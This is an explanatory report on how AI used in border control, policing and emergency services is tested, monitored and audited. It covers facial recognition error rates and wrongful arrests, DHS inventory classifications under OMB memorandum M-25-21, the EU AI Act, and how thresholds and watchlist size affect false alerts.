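# Testing, monitoring and auditing AI in border, surveillance and emergency operations

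## What these systems do and how they go wrong

Border forces, police and emergency services use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces, search luggage, score travellers, detect gunshots, sort emergency calls and translate interviews. The software usually produces a name, an alarm, a number or a passage of text, and an official decides what to do about it. A mistake by either the software or the official can put an innocent person in jail or delay an ambulance. Assurance means producing evidence that such a system is fit for a stated use and having someone other than its builder check that evidence.

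The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) oversees border control, immigration enforcement, airport screening, the Coast Guard and disaster relief, and publishes an inventory of its AI uses. The January 2026 edition lists 238 uses. Of these, 86 serve law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS classed 35 of those 86 as high-impact, the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reported 83 uses and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reported 51.

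Other published counts differ. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) gives figures only for active uses, which total 205, while *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) categorizes all 238 entries. The other 33 are probably retired tools. Even 238 is incomplete, because the inventory leaves out classified and sensitive uses, and DHS lists everyday commercial office software separately.

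### What comes out, and what an officer does next

Verification is a one-to-one check. A traveller presents a passport at a gate, and the software compares the face on camera with the passport photograph. If the two match, the gate opens; otherwise, the traveller goes to a desk where an officer takes over.

Identification is one-to-many, meaning the software searches a face against a database or watchlist to find who it might be. Live facial recognition searches the faces of passers-by from a camera feed in real time. Retrospective facial recognition searches a stored image, such as a CCTV still, after the event. The officer then stops somebody or opens a line of enquiry. The same system can do both verification and identification. According to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, CBP's traveller systems do both, and Mobile Fortify, a phone app for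 immigration agents, sends faces and fingerprints from the street to those systems. Good results at a passport gate are therefore weak evidence of how well the app works.

Detection tools report that something is present but do not identify individuals. Baggage software outlines a possible knife and a screener opens the bag; a gunshot sensor sends a location and a patrol car drives there. The law and policy journal Just Security describes a CBP system that distinguishes people, animals and vehicles along the border. DHS has retired a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

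Errors in a risk score are harder to notice, because nothing signals that a score is too high. From 2019 until its retirement in 2026, ICE's "Hurricane Score" rated noncitizens living in the community while their cases were pending. Scores ran from one to five, and a higher score was meant to indicate a greater chance of absconding. Officers could consider the score when deciding how closely to supervise someone.

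Some emergency tools rank who needs help first, such as which caller gets the first ambulance, while others locate damage, such as streets wrecked by a flood. The Federal Emergency Management Agency uses machine learning to assess damage from geographic data, according to the Potomac Officers Club. Other tools process language. ICE uses machine translation for interviews, commercial language models to sort tips from the public, and a Palantir product called ELITE to extract addresses from records as enforcement leads. Officers who rely on a machine translation usually cannot check it because they don't speak the language.

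### One alert, from camera to stop

In November 2025 and February 2026, the UK Home Office's Immigration Enforcement ran live facial recognition at Holyhead, the Welsh port where ferries from Dublin arrive, to look for people returning in breach of deportation orders. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy* and its *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2025) describe the steps in enough detail to follow a single alert and see where errors can occur.

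**Reference image.** Staff load the watchlist no more than 24 hours before the deployment starts. The software turns each photograph into a template, a string of numbers that describes the face. Passport-style pictures work best. An old picture may no longer resemble its subject, and if a picture is filed under the wrong name, officers will go after the wrong person even if the rest of the system works well.

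**Capture conditions.** A camera films passengers as they walk through the "zone of recognition", the area where it can take a good enough picture. Current systems typically need 50 to 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and an ordinary two-megapixel camera can cover three or four people side by side at that resolution. Strong sunlight, a crowd or a lowered head spoils the image. If too many faces arrive at once, the software may skip frames to catch up and can miss a person on the watchlist. Capture is even harder at other sites, such as those where CBP has proposed photographing people inside vehicles moving at up to 20 miles per hour, according to the privacy group EPIC.

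**Model.** The software finds each face, makes a template from it, compares that template with those on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. A higher score means the two faces are more alike by this model's measure. The score is not the probability that both faces belong to the same person, though it is easy to misread as one.

The **threshold** is the score at or above which the system raises an alert. At Holyhead it is 0.64. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alerts but more misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Where to set it depends on which error the agency would rather make, so it cannot be decided on engineering grounds alone.

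**Human check.** A police officer compares the two pictures. If they seem to match, an immigration officer also compares them. If that officer agrees, a colleague gets a description of the passenger. Under the procedures, an alert must not automatically lead to a stop. But both reviewers see the same two images, which the software chose because they look alike, so the second opinion adds less than it seems to.

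**Action taken.** The colleague approaches the passenger, establishes identity, nationality and legal status, and decides what to do.

The worst documented failures happened at the last two steps, mostly after retrospective searches. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that software in Jacksonville flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for a man selling a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in custody. The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor, but the only other known investigative step was a photo line-up. In a lawsuit over another arrest in the area, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explains why a line-up is poor corroboration. The software selects someone who looks like the culprit, and police choose the other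 faces for their likeness to that person rather than to the culprit, so the witness tends to pick the person the software picked.

Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer on the case had checked the facial recognition match against her driving licence photograph and social media accounts, so the human check also relied on likeness. Bank records showing that she was shopping in Tennessee at the time cleared her. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky held that the US constitution forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, and allowed a suit against a detective over a similar arrest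 to proceed.

Live systems cause milder versions of the same problem. In central London, facial recognition software mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy in April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

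### False alerts and misses

The system can give a false alert for someone who is not on the watchlist, or miss someone who is. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for forces in England and Wales, gives an example of how to measure each error. If ten people on the watchlist pass the camera and nine set off a correct alert, the system has missed one and its true positive identification rate is 90%. If 1,000 people pass and one who is not on the list sets off an alert, the false positive identification rate is 0.1%.

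The same two errors exist for the other kinds of system, but different people pay for them.

| Kind of system | A false alert | A miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | An honest traveller waits at a desk and may lose a flight | An impostor enters, at the public's risk |
| Identification | An innocent person faces a stop, questions or arrest | A wanted person walks on, at the risk of later victims |
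| Detection | Staff search a harmless bag, or a crew drives out to nothing | A weapon gets aboard, or nobody looks for the swimmer |
| Risk score | A person who would have complied lives under tighter control | A person whom officers judged safe absconds |
| Emergency triage and mapping | Crews go to a minor case while others wait | A patient or a street gets help late |
| Language tools | The record holds a statement that the speaker never made | A threat, or a ground for asylum, drops out of the record |

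An agency learns about many of its false alerts, at least in live use, because each one leads to an encounter or a rejected match that somebody logs, but a miss leaves no record. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives results from Holyhead, including the February runs. Its rows add up to 10,264 faces, two alerts and no incorrect ones, against watchlists of between 1,942 and 6,535 people. The table has columns for alerts, interventions, arrests and the incorrect alert rate, but none for misses. Its figures would be the same if two people on the watchlist had passed through the port and the software had flagged both, or if ten had passed through and it had missed eight.

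Two of the February entries record an intervention and an arrest with no alert. The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches* reports that the Home Office did not say how those arrests were linked to the system. The system may have missed people whom officers happened to catch, or the arrests may have had nothing to do with the watchlist.

In a process called "seeding", staff volunteers are put on a test watchlist and walk past the camera, and the operators count how many of them set off an alert. According to the Home Office policy, this is the only way to measure the true positive rate and happens at the start of a deployment, but the published table gives no result from it. Seeding probably overstates the true positive rate, because a volunteer strolling past a camera is easier to recognise than someone who has seen the warning signs and pulled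 down a cap.

Published accuracy claims therefore tend to cover the errors that agencies can count. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the London force's commissioner cites 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year. This is good evidence that the system rarely flags passers-by wrongly, but it doesn't show how many wanted people the system missed.

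### Assurance, testing, monitoring and audit

Writers on AI use the terms testing, monitoring and auditing loosely. Testing means running a system on cases with known correct answers, called the ground truth, and scoring its output. Most testing happens before deployment, though an operational test takes place on site, with the staff and under the conditions of real use. Monitoring means watching the system while it works to notice when its performance changes. An audit is an examination against set criteria by someone who can report failure, usually after the system is in use.

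Assurance covers testing, monitoring and auditing, along with the process that produced the system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between audit and assurance from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements and assurance also examines how the firm produced them. They describe AI audits as looking mainly at outcomes after deployment and tending to be punitive, while assurance runs through a system's whole life and aims to improve it. They want outsiders to carry out assurance, to avoid conflicts of interest.

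At Holyhead, the volunteers' walk is a test, while the operator's log of every alert and the commander's two-hourly review are monitoring. The written authority for each deployment must be open to independent inspection, and such an inspection would be an audit. Assurance would be the assembled case, checked by someone outside the team, that the whole arrangement finds the people it is meant to find without placing an unacceptable burden on everyone else.

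None of the parts can replace the others. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that tests before deployment give a narrow view, since conditions shift and people change their behaviour in response to the system. After deployment, though, the correct answers may come late or never. Access differs as well: internal teams can inspect the model and its training data, while outside researchers can often only feed in inputs and look at outputs. (Vadlamani and colleagues call the continuous version "auditing", where most agencies would say monitoring.)

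### Why security settings are harder

This evidence is harder to get than it would be for a parcel-sorting system because targets are rare, some people try to evade detection, operations are often secret, and some of the people affected cannot complain.

British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. One error in 330,000 is a very low rate, but the only alert was wrong because the base rate (how common the thing sought is among those examined) was close to zero. A low base rate also makes a system hard to test because there are few correct alerts to measure, and the two at Holyhead are far too few to estimate a hit rate.

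The people these systems look for have reason to avoid them. The Home Office chose Holyhead because intelligence showed that deportees were using the Common Travel Area, within which British and Irish citizens move freely, to get round immigration controls. Signs mark the cameras, and officers have no power to make anyone walk past them. People evading the controls may learn where the cameras are and avoid them, so the hit rate can fall after launch week even if the software stays the same.

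Agencies also withhold a good deal of information, sometimes with good reason, because details can help people evade detection. The US Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* states that the department withheld some information as sensitive to law enforcement. ICE had been using its interview translation tool for about a year before the DHS inventory listed it as deployed. But the Home Office publishes its threshold, watchlist sizes and face counts, which suggests that some agencies withhold more than security requires.

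Most organisations rely on complaints to find errors that their own checks missed, but complaints rarely reveal errors in these systems. A traveller may never learn that a score exists. Someone deported after a mistranslated interview is in another country, perhaps without a lawyer. Lipps came home to unpaid bills and eventually lost her house, car and dog because of them. In January 2026 the DHS inventory showed that ICE had not yet set up an appeal process for Mobile Fortify, which agents had been using since May 2025. The ACLU has identified at least 15 people whom US police have arrested since 2019 because of incorrect facial recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, since the ACLU can count only the cases that come to light.

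## Deciding which systems need full checks

No agency has the resources to run every check on every tool, and a program that suggests meeting times doesn't need a street trial. Governments therefore sort AI uses by the harm they could do and require full checks only for the more dangerous ones. The agency or the supplier usually does this sorting itself, on paper. If they put a system in the lower class, most of the later duties don't apply, and the agency can legally use it without anyone testing it, monitoring it or offering an appeal.

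### The "principal basis" test

US federal agencies sort their AI systems under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. This memorandum comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10, and uses a single class, high-impact AI, instead of the earlier separate classes for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety.

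No later memorandum seems to have amended M-25-21. No title on OMB's list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 suggests a change, and OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) concerns contracts for large language models. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, still treated M-25-21 as the controlling text in August 2026, in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026).

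For each use, an agency has to decide whether the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and whether that decision or action has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services, or on public safety or critical infrastructure. Decisions by police and border forces nearly always have such an effect, so the classification depends on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for them.

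OMB doesn't define "a principal basis". M-24-10 used the same phrase, and Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argued that "a" means the output need only be one important factor in the decision. M-25-21 supports a broad reading in one respect, because a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But agencies that want a narrow category rely on a footnote, which says that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself if its output isn't a principal basis for the result.

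OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They cover most of the systems in border, police and emergency work:

- safety-critical functions of emergency services
- biometric identification, identification of suspects, risk assessments of individuals and weapon detection in law enforcement
- tracking of private vehicles over time in public spaces
- risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek entry, asylum or another immigration status
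- one-to-many biometric searches in publicly accessible places
- translation, when an interaction directly informs an agency's decision.

Read literally, the presumption covers AI in these categories only when it "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency can avoid the presumption by denying that its AI plays that role. In practice, agencies presume that the listed uses are high-impact and then argue that some are not.

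### What high-impact status requires

An agency must apply seven minimum practices to each high-impact use:

1. **Testing before deployment**, designed to reflect results in the real world. An agency that can't see the supplier's code or model must find another way, such as querying the service and examining its answers.
2. **An impact assessment**, covering the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
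3. **Ongoing monitoring** for changes in performance, in the system or in the way staff use it.
4. **Training** for operators, specific to the system and repeated periodically.
5. **Human oversight**, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Human review and appeal** for people whom a decision harms, "when appropriate".
7. **Feedback** from users and the public, again where appropriate.

This outline of assurance is reasonable but has gaps. The independent reviewer works for the same agency. OMB sets no minimum accuracy for systems, and phrases such as "where feasible" leave a lot to the agency's judgment. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document their compliance. Enforcement relies on reports to OMB, since the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

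An agency has four ways to avoid some or all of the seven practices. Two depend on its Chief AI Officer, a senior official every agency must appoint.

| Way out | Who decides | Condition | What the agency still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination that a presumed use is not high-impact | An "appropriate" official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing | The use does not meet the definition | A public summary with reasons |
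| Pilot | The Chief AI Officer certifies it | Limited scale and duration; people can opt in or out when possible | The seven practices "where practicable" |
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision | A practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The remaining practices, yearly recertification, a report to OMB and a public summary |
| Exclusion | Nobody; it applies automatically | The AI is part of a national security system, or an intelligence agency uses it | None of the seven practices under M-25-21 |

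A waiver is the most transparent of these, because the agency has to name the check it will skip and defend the choice every year. It also takes the most work, and agencies rarely use it. One of the few examples in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is for a document search tool at the Los Alamos laboratory, even though the Department of Energy had labelled the tool not high-impact. A determination that a use is not high-impact takes a written note and needs no annual renewal, so an agency that can argue for one has little reason to seek a waiver.

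The exclusion for intelligence agencies also covers DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which counts as part of the intelligence community. The office has a domestic focus and has developed AI tools, including some for analysing Americans' social media posts. Just Security points out that, because of the exclusion, the office's tools do not appear in the DHS inventory.

### How DHS used the rules

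The January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop. DHS therefore exempted almost as many uses as it accepted as high-impact. Its usual reason was that the tool supports a decision without being the principal basis for it. DHS exempted ELITE, the Palantir tool that extracts addresses for enforcement leads, because, it said, the outputs are only addresses in a standard format. That is a narrow view, because officers use the addresses to decide where to go, and a wrong one may send them to a stranger's home.

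FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 such exemptions among about 3,600 entries across the government. DHS has less than 7% of the entries but more than 40% of the exemptions. Some of that gap is to be expected, because policing and immigration fall squarely within the presumed categories and a science agency's work mostly doesn't. The counts are also rough. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that agencies report their own uses and that some offices are unsure what to include.

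Even before M-25-21, DHS had presumed that all its immigration uses of AI affected rights, then withdrawn that judgment in many cases, as Just Security recounts. One system it left out was CBP's detector of people, animals and vehicles along the border, because an agent reviews each detection before acting. Yet the detector is meant to start a process that can end in someone's detention.

By the April deadline, some departments had updated their inventories. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, while the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from some of their uses. DHS and the Department of Justice published no update. The FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, had listed nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, without completing the required impact assessments,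 according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

A partial shutdown had restricted DHS's work since mid-February, which excuses part of the delay. But on 30 April OMB issued a memorandum on reopening the department, and the revised inventory appeared only in July. Because it was late, nobody outside DHS could tell for three months which uses complied. In January several had not, including the face-matching app Mobile Fortify. The late publication doesn't prove that DHS had skipped the checks.

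FedScoop compared the July edition with January's and found changes in both directions:

- **Downgraded with a reason.** US Citizenship and Immigration Services uses the Consular Consolidated Database, with facial recognition, to look for fraud in visa applications. DHS now calls it an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision.
- **Downgraded without a reason.** CBP changed "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" to "determined not" high-impact, gave no explanation and erased the risk-management entries it had filled in earlier.
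- **Returned to pilot.** ICE moved its licence-plate capture tool back to a pilot and deleted its risk-management entries, though DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025.
- **Upgraded.** The Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, became high-impact. DHS described its safeguards but marked an appeal process as not applicable.

CBP's silence seems inconsistent with M-25-21, which requires a public summary and justification for each determination unless law or government policy prevents it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, complained to FedScoop that the decision that most needs an explanation is the one explained least. The deletion also removes evidence that a later auditor would want in order to find out whether CBP had completed those checks and to review any it had.

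The licence-plate entry is even odder. MeriTalk reported early in 2026 that the tool's impact assessment and independent evaluation were unfinished and that it had no fail-safe. A high-impact tool with these gaps had to comply by April or stop, whereas a pilot can continue. But OMB wrote the pilot exemption for "a proposed AI use case", which hardly describes a tool that has been in use for months, and drivers cannot easily opt out of having their plates read. ICE may have cut the tool back to a small trial, but it published no scale, end date or reason that would let anyone check.

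### The European Union's list

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) starts from lists of uses, some of which Article 5 bans outright. Police may not predict solely from profiling or personality traits that a person will commit a crime, and nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV. Live facial recognition for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces is also illegal, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must permit it, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use, in advance unless the case is urgent. According to the Act's preamble, border-control areas are not publicly accessible spaces, so this ban does not apply there.

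Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the high-risk uses, which include remote biometric identification, assessments of the reliability of evidence, risk assessments of migrants, help with deciding asylum and visa applications, and the triage of emergency calls. Simple one-to-one verification is not on the list. Like M-25-21, the Act excludes systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes.

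The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider does most of the testing and documentation. A police force or border agency, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if it presents a serious risk. For a retrospective face search in a criminal investigation, the deployer also needs authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. The first search to identify a possible suspect is exempt if it rests on objective facts linked to the crime. This exception is sizeable because wrongful arrests such as those in the United States tend to begin with a first search of this kind. The Act still forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal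 effects based solely on the search result.

Before first using a system, a public authority must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The authority describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what specific harms they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national regulator. Under the Act, the authority need not provide an independent reviewer's comments or the evidence of benefit that M-25-21 requires.

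Providers and public authorities must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Journalists therefore cannot use the database to find out whether a European police force has a licence-plate tool, although they can learn from the DHS website that ICE has one.

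Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses, including law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The bans on police uses stayed in force.

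### A search tool that an officer "only consults"

Suppose an officer is deciding a visa application. She enters the applicant's name and photograph, and a tool returns a few earlier applications that may belong to the same person. The tool makes no recommendation, and the officer reads the results and decides herself.

Under M-25-21 the tool probably starts in a presumed category, since it contributes to the vetting of foreign nationals, and a refusal has a significant effect on the applicant. Whether it needs full checks then depends on whether its output is a principal basis for the decision. The most detailed official reading of that term comes from OPM, which consulted OMB but was writing only about hiring, and whose views do not bind other agencies. OPM looks at what actually justifies a decision. If the officer opens the earlier file, confirms that it concerns the same person and gives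 reasons drawn from the file, the search result is not a principal basis. If she only writes "matches a previous refusal" and rejects the application, the search result is a principal basis, even though a human signed the form.

The same software could therefore be high-impact in one office and exempt in another. To tell which, the agency has to find out how often officers open the original record and how often they reject a suggested match. That requires testing and monitoring, which exempt tools don't have to undergo. The reason DHS gave for exempting the consular database, as FedScoop reports it, describes what the tool does but includes no evidence of how officers use it.

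OPM's reasoning also works less well for a search tool than for a tool that summarizes job applications. A hiring official can catch a bad summary by reading the whole application, whereas the visa officer can't read the whole database. She may spot a false match, but if the tool fails to return a relevant record, nothing on her screen will show that it is missing. OMB counts an AI application that "silently declines to take an action" as a source of risk.

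The tool is also on the EU's list of high-risk uses, because it helps an authority examine visa applications. Article 6(3) lets the provider argue that it is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. The preamble's examples of such tasks include searching and indexing files, so a plain name search would probably qualify. The argument is harder to make if the tool matches faces, because identifying people in a migration setting is itself a listed use. The exemption is unavailable if the tool profiles applicants, for example by ranking them by likelihood of fraud.

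A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before putting the system into service, and national authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* reports that the Commission tried and failed to remove the registration duty in the 2026 amendment. A name search could therefore escape full checks under either the EU or US rules. In the EU, regulators could see the register entry and the provider's reasoning, but the public could not. In the US, the public could see the entry and, if the agency followed the rules, the reason for the exemption.

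### How wide the category should be

The agencies argue for a narrow category partly to limit costs and partly to keep checks proportionate. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) presents the single high-impact class as a way to concentrate extra diligence where rights or safety are at stake, while AI officers promote adoption elsewhere. OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* argues that without clear rules, employees avoid trying new tools because they would take the blame for failures while others got the benefits. Delay also harms people, and OPM cites an average of 87 days to fill a federal job. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes a related complaint about Europe, arguing that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only delayed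 the problem.

This argument has some merit, because a reviewer who spends a month on an office chatbot has a month less for facial recognition. But the 87 days show only that hiring is slow, not how much of the delay comes from AI safeguards. Agencies could also have expected the practices, since they had been working on similar ones under M-24-10 since March 2024.

Critics reply that the test uses the wrong criterion. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT objects that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still escape every safeguard. Anex-Ries adds, and OPM agrees, that high-impact status does not ban a tool's use. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis, and that it would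 be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

Friedler's test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover nearly every tool an officer uses in reaching a decision. That would be unworkable if every tool needed the same documentation, but OMB already tells agencies to keep their checks proportionate to the risk and to streamline approvals for closely related uses. Wrongly exempting a tool is also worse than wrongly labeling it high-impact, because the agency gives up the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake. A wrong high-impact label wastes staff time, but the agency can correct it later.

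For police and border tools, the critics have the better argument, at least until agencies can show that officers reach their own conclusions. Even OPM, which wants wider use of AI, would exempt résumé-screening software only if the agency establishes its accuracy through sampling and quality assurance, with particular attention to decisions that would remove an applicant. A border agency could do the same for a search tool by sampling refusals each month and checking whether the officer opened the original record.

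## Setting acceptable error rates

Once an agency has decided that a system needs full checks, it has to say in advance what result would count as failure. "Accurate enough to help officers" is useless for this, because nearly any result fits it. A requirement that a test can fail names the intended use, the conditions, the harm that each kind of error does, the limits on each error, and how well the existing process performs. For live facial recognition in a shopping street, it might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

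- **Use:** find people wanted by the courts, from a watchlist of up to 2,000 images. An officer checks every alert before anyone approaches the person.
- **Conditions:** daylight, up to 30,000 passers-by a day, and watchlist pictures in which the face is at least 100 pixels wide.
- **Harms:** a false alert may lead officers to stop an innocent person, and a miss leaves a wanted person at large.
- **Limits:** the system finds at least 80% of volunteers on a test watchlist and raises no more than three false alerts a day.
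- **Comparison:** the arrests and mistaken stops that the same officers would make in the same hours with printed photographs.

The conditions matter because a threshold can't make up for bad pictures. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) describes four false alerts at Essex Police, an English force. Two came from low-quality watchlist images. Another involved a side-on picture of a missing child and scored 75, above the force's threshold of 55.

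Agencies often get the comparison between software and human accuracy wrong. Policing Insight compares a 99% success rate for British police search software with error rates of about a third for people in two standard face-matching tests. The 99% measures only how often a search returns the right person when that person is in the database, not how many wrong people it also returns. An officer then has to pick from the results, a task people do badly. A fairer comparison would test officers on the same cases with and without the software.

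### How many alerts are right

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the crowd. If P people pass the camera and W of them are on the watchlist:

Positive predictive value = (W × TPIR) ÷ [(W × TPIR) + (P − W) × FPIR]

The first term is the expected number of correct alerts, and the last is the expected number of false ones.

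The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Corsight software that Essex uses. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89% at threshold 55. With a watchlist of 1,800 images, the laboratory expects a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 57,000. Suppose 30,000 people pass and 20 of them are on the watchlist. On average, the system would find 17.8 of the 20 and raise about 0.5 false alerts among the other 29,980, so about 97% of alerts would be right.

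At an FPIR of 0.17%, the same crowd would set off about 51 false alerts, and only 26% of alerts would be correct. The laboratory measured that FPIR with the same software at the same threshold, changing only the watchlist, which had 180,000 images.

University of Cambridge researchers found a TPIR of 50.7% for the Essex system at threshold 55, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. With that TPIR and the lower FPIR, the system would find only about ten of the 20 people, yet about 95% of its alerts would still be right. A force that publishes only the share of correct alerts could therefore miss half the people it is looking for without anyone noticing. Essex counted 350 positive alerts and four false ones in about 2.6 million faces, so roughly 99% were right, but that doesn't show whether its TPIR is nearer 89% or 51%.

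The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate. With a TPIR of 89% and the lower FPIR, it drops from 97% to 77% if two wanted people pass instead of 20. British Transport Police, whose station trial produced one false alert and no correct ones, told EC1 Echo (*Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*) that it had deliberately looked only for serious offenders. This is easier to justify than using a long list of minor suspects, but it produces few correct alerts to set against any false ones.

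Press reports often confuse positive predictive value with the FPIR. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports an "81 per cent" error rate from early London trials in which only eight of 42 matches were correct. That is a good reason for officers to distrust an alert, but it doesn't mean the system flagged 81% of passers-by.

### Why longer watchlists cause more false alerts

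The software compares each face with every image on the watchlist, so a longer list gives a stranger more chances to resemble somebody. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out the usual model in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. Let FMR, the false match rate, be the chance that one comparison between two different people reaches the threshold. With N images on the list:

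FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR

The approximation works while N × FMR is small. An FPIR of 0.17% with 180,000 images implies about one false match per 106 million comparisons. A list a hundredth as long should give a hundredth of the FPIR, which is how the National Physical Laboratory arrived at 1 in 57,000. The laboratory did not run the test with the shorter list, and it assumed that the TPIR would stay about the same.

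Most one-to-many algorithms work this way, but NIST warns that a significant minority do not. Some adjust their scores to keep the FPIR level as the list grows. An agency should therefore test its own software with lists of different lengths before relying on the shortcut.

Watchlists vary a good deal in size. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records 9,233 images for the city centre on 12 December 2025 and 2,734 for a shopping precinct the next day. If the threshold was the same, then under the model the FPIR would be more than three times as high in the city centre. Airport boarding is easier because the software needs to search only the passengers on one flight. NIST simulated this with lists of 420 people.

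### Choosing a threshold

Raising the Corsight threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the FPIR, but it also lowers the TPIR. The table applies the National Physical Laboratory's rates to the crowd of 30,000, with 20 wanted people and a watchlist of 18,000. The last column compares each threshold with the next higher one.

| Threshold | Wanted people found | False alerts | Extra false alerts per extra person found |
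|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 16.6 | 0 | – |
| 60 | 17.3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 55 | 17.9 | 5 | 7 |
| 50 | 18.3 | 16 | 22 |
| 45 | 18.8 | 36 | 49 |

Each step down finds about half a person more, at a rapidly rising price. To choose a threshold, the agency has to decide how many false alerts it would accept to avoid one miss. In symbols, it wants the lowest value of:

Total cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alerts × cost of a false alert)

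If a force thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alert, it should stop lowering the threshold at 55, because going down to 50 adds 22 false alerts for each extra person correctly identified. A watchlist of 1,800 produces a tenth as many false alerts, so the same force should then go down to 45. A senior official has to choose the ratio of harm between misses and false alerts and write down the reasons for it. The ratio should differ between a search for shoplifters and a search for a kidnapped child.

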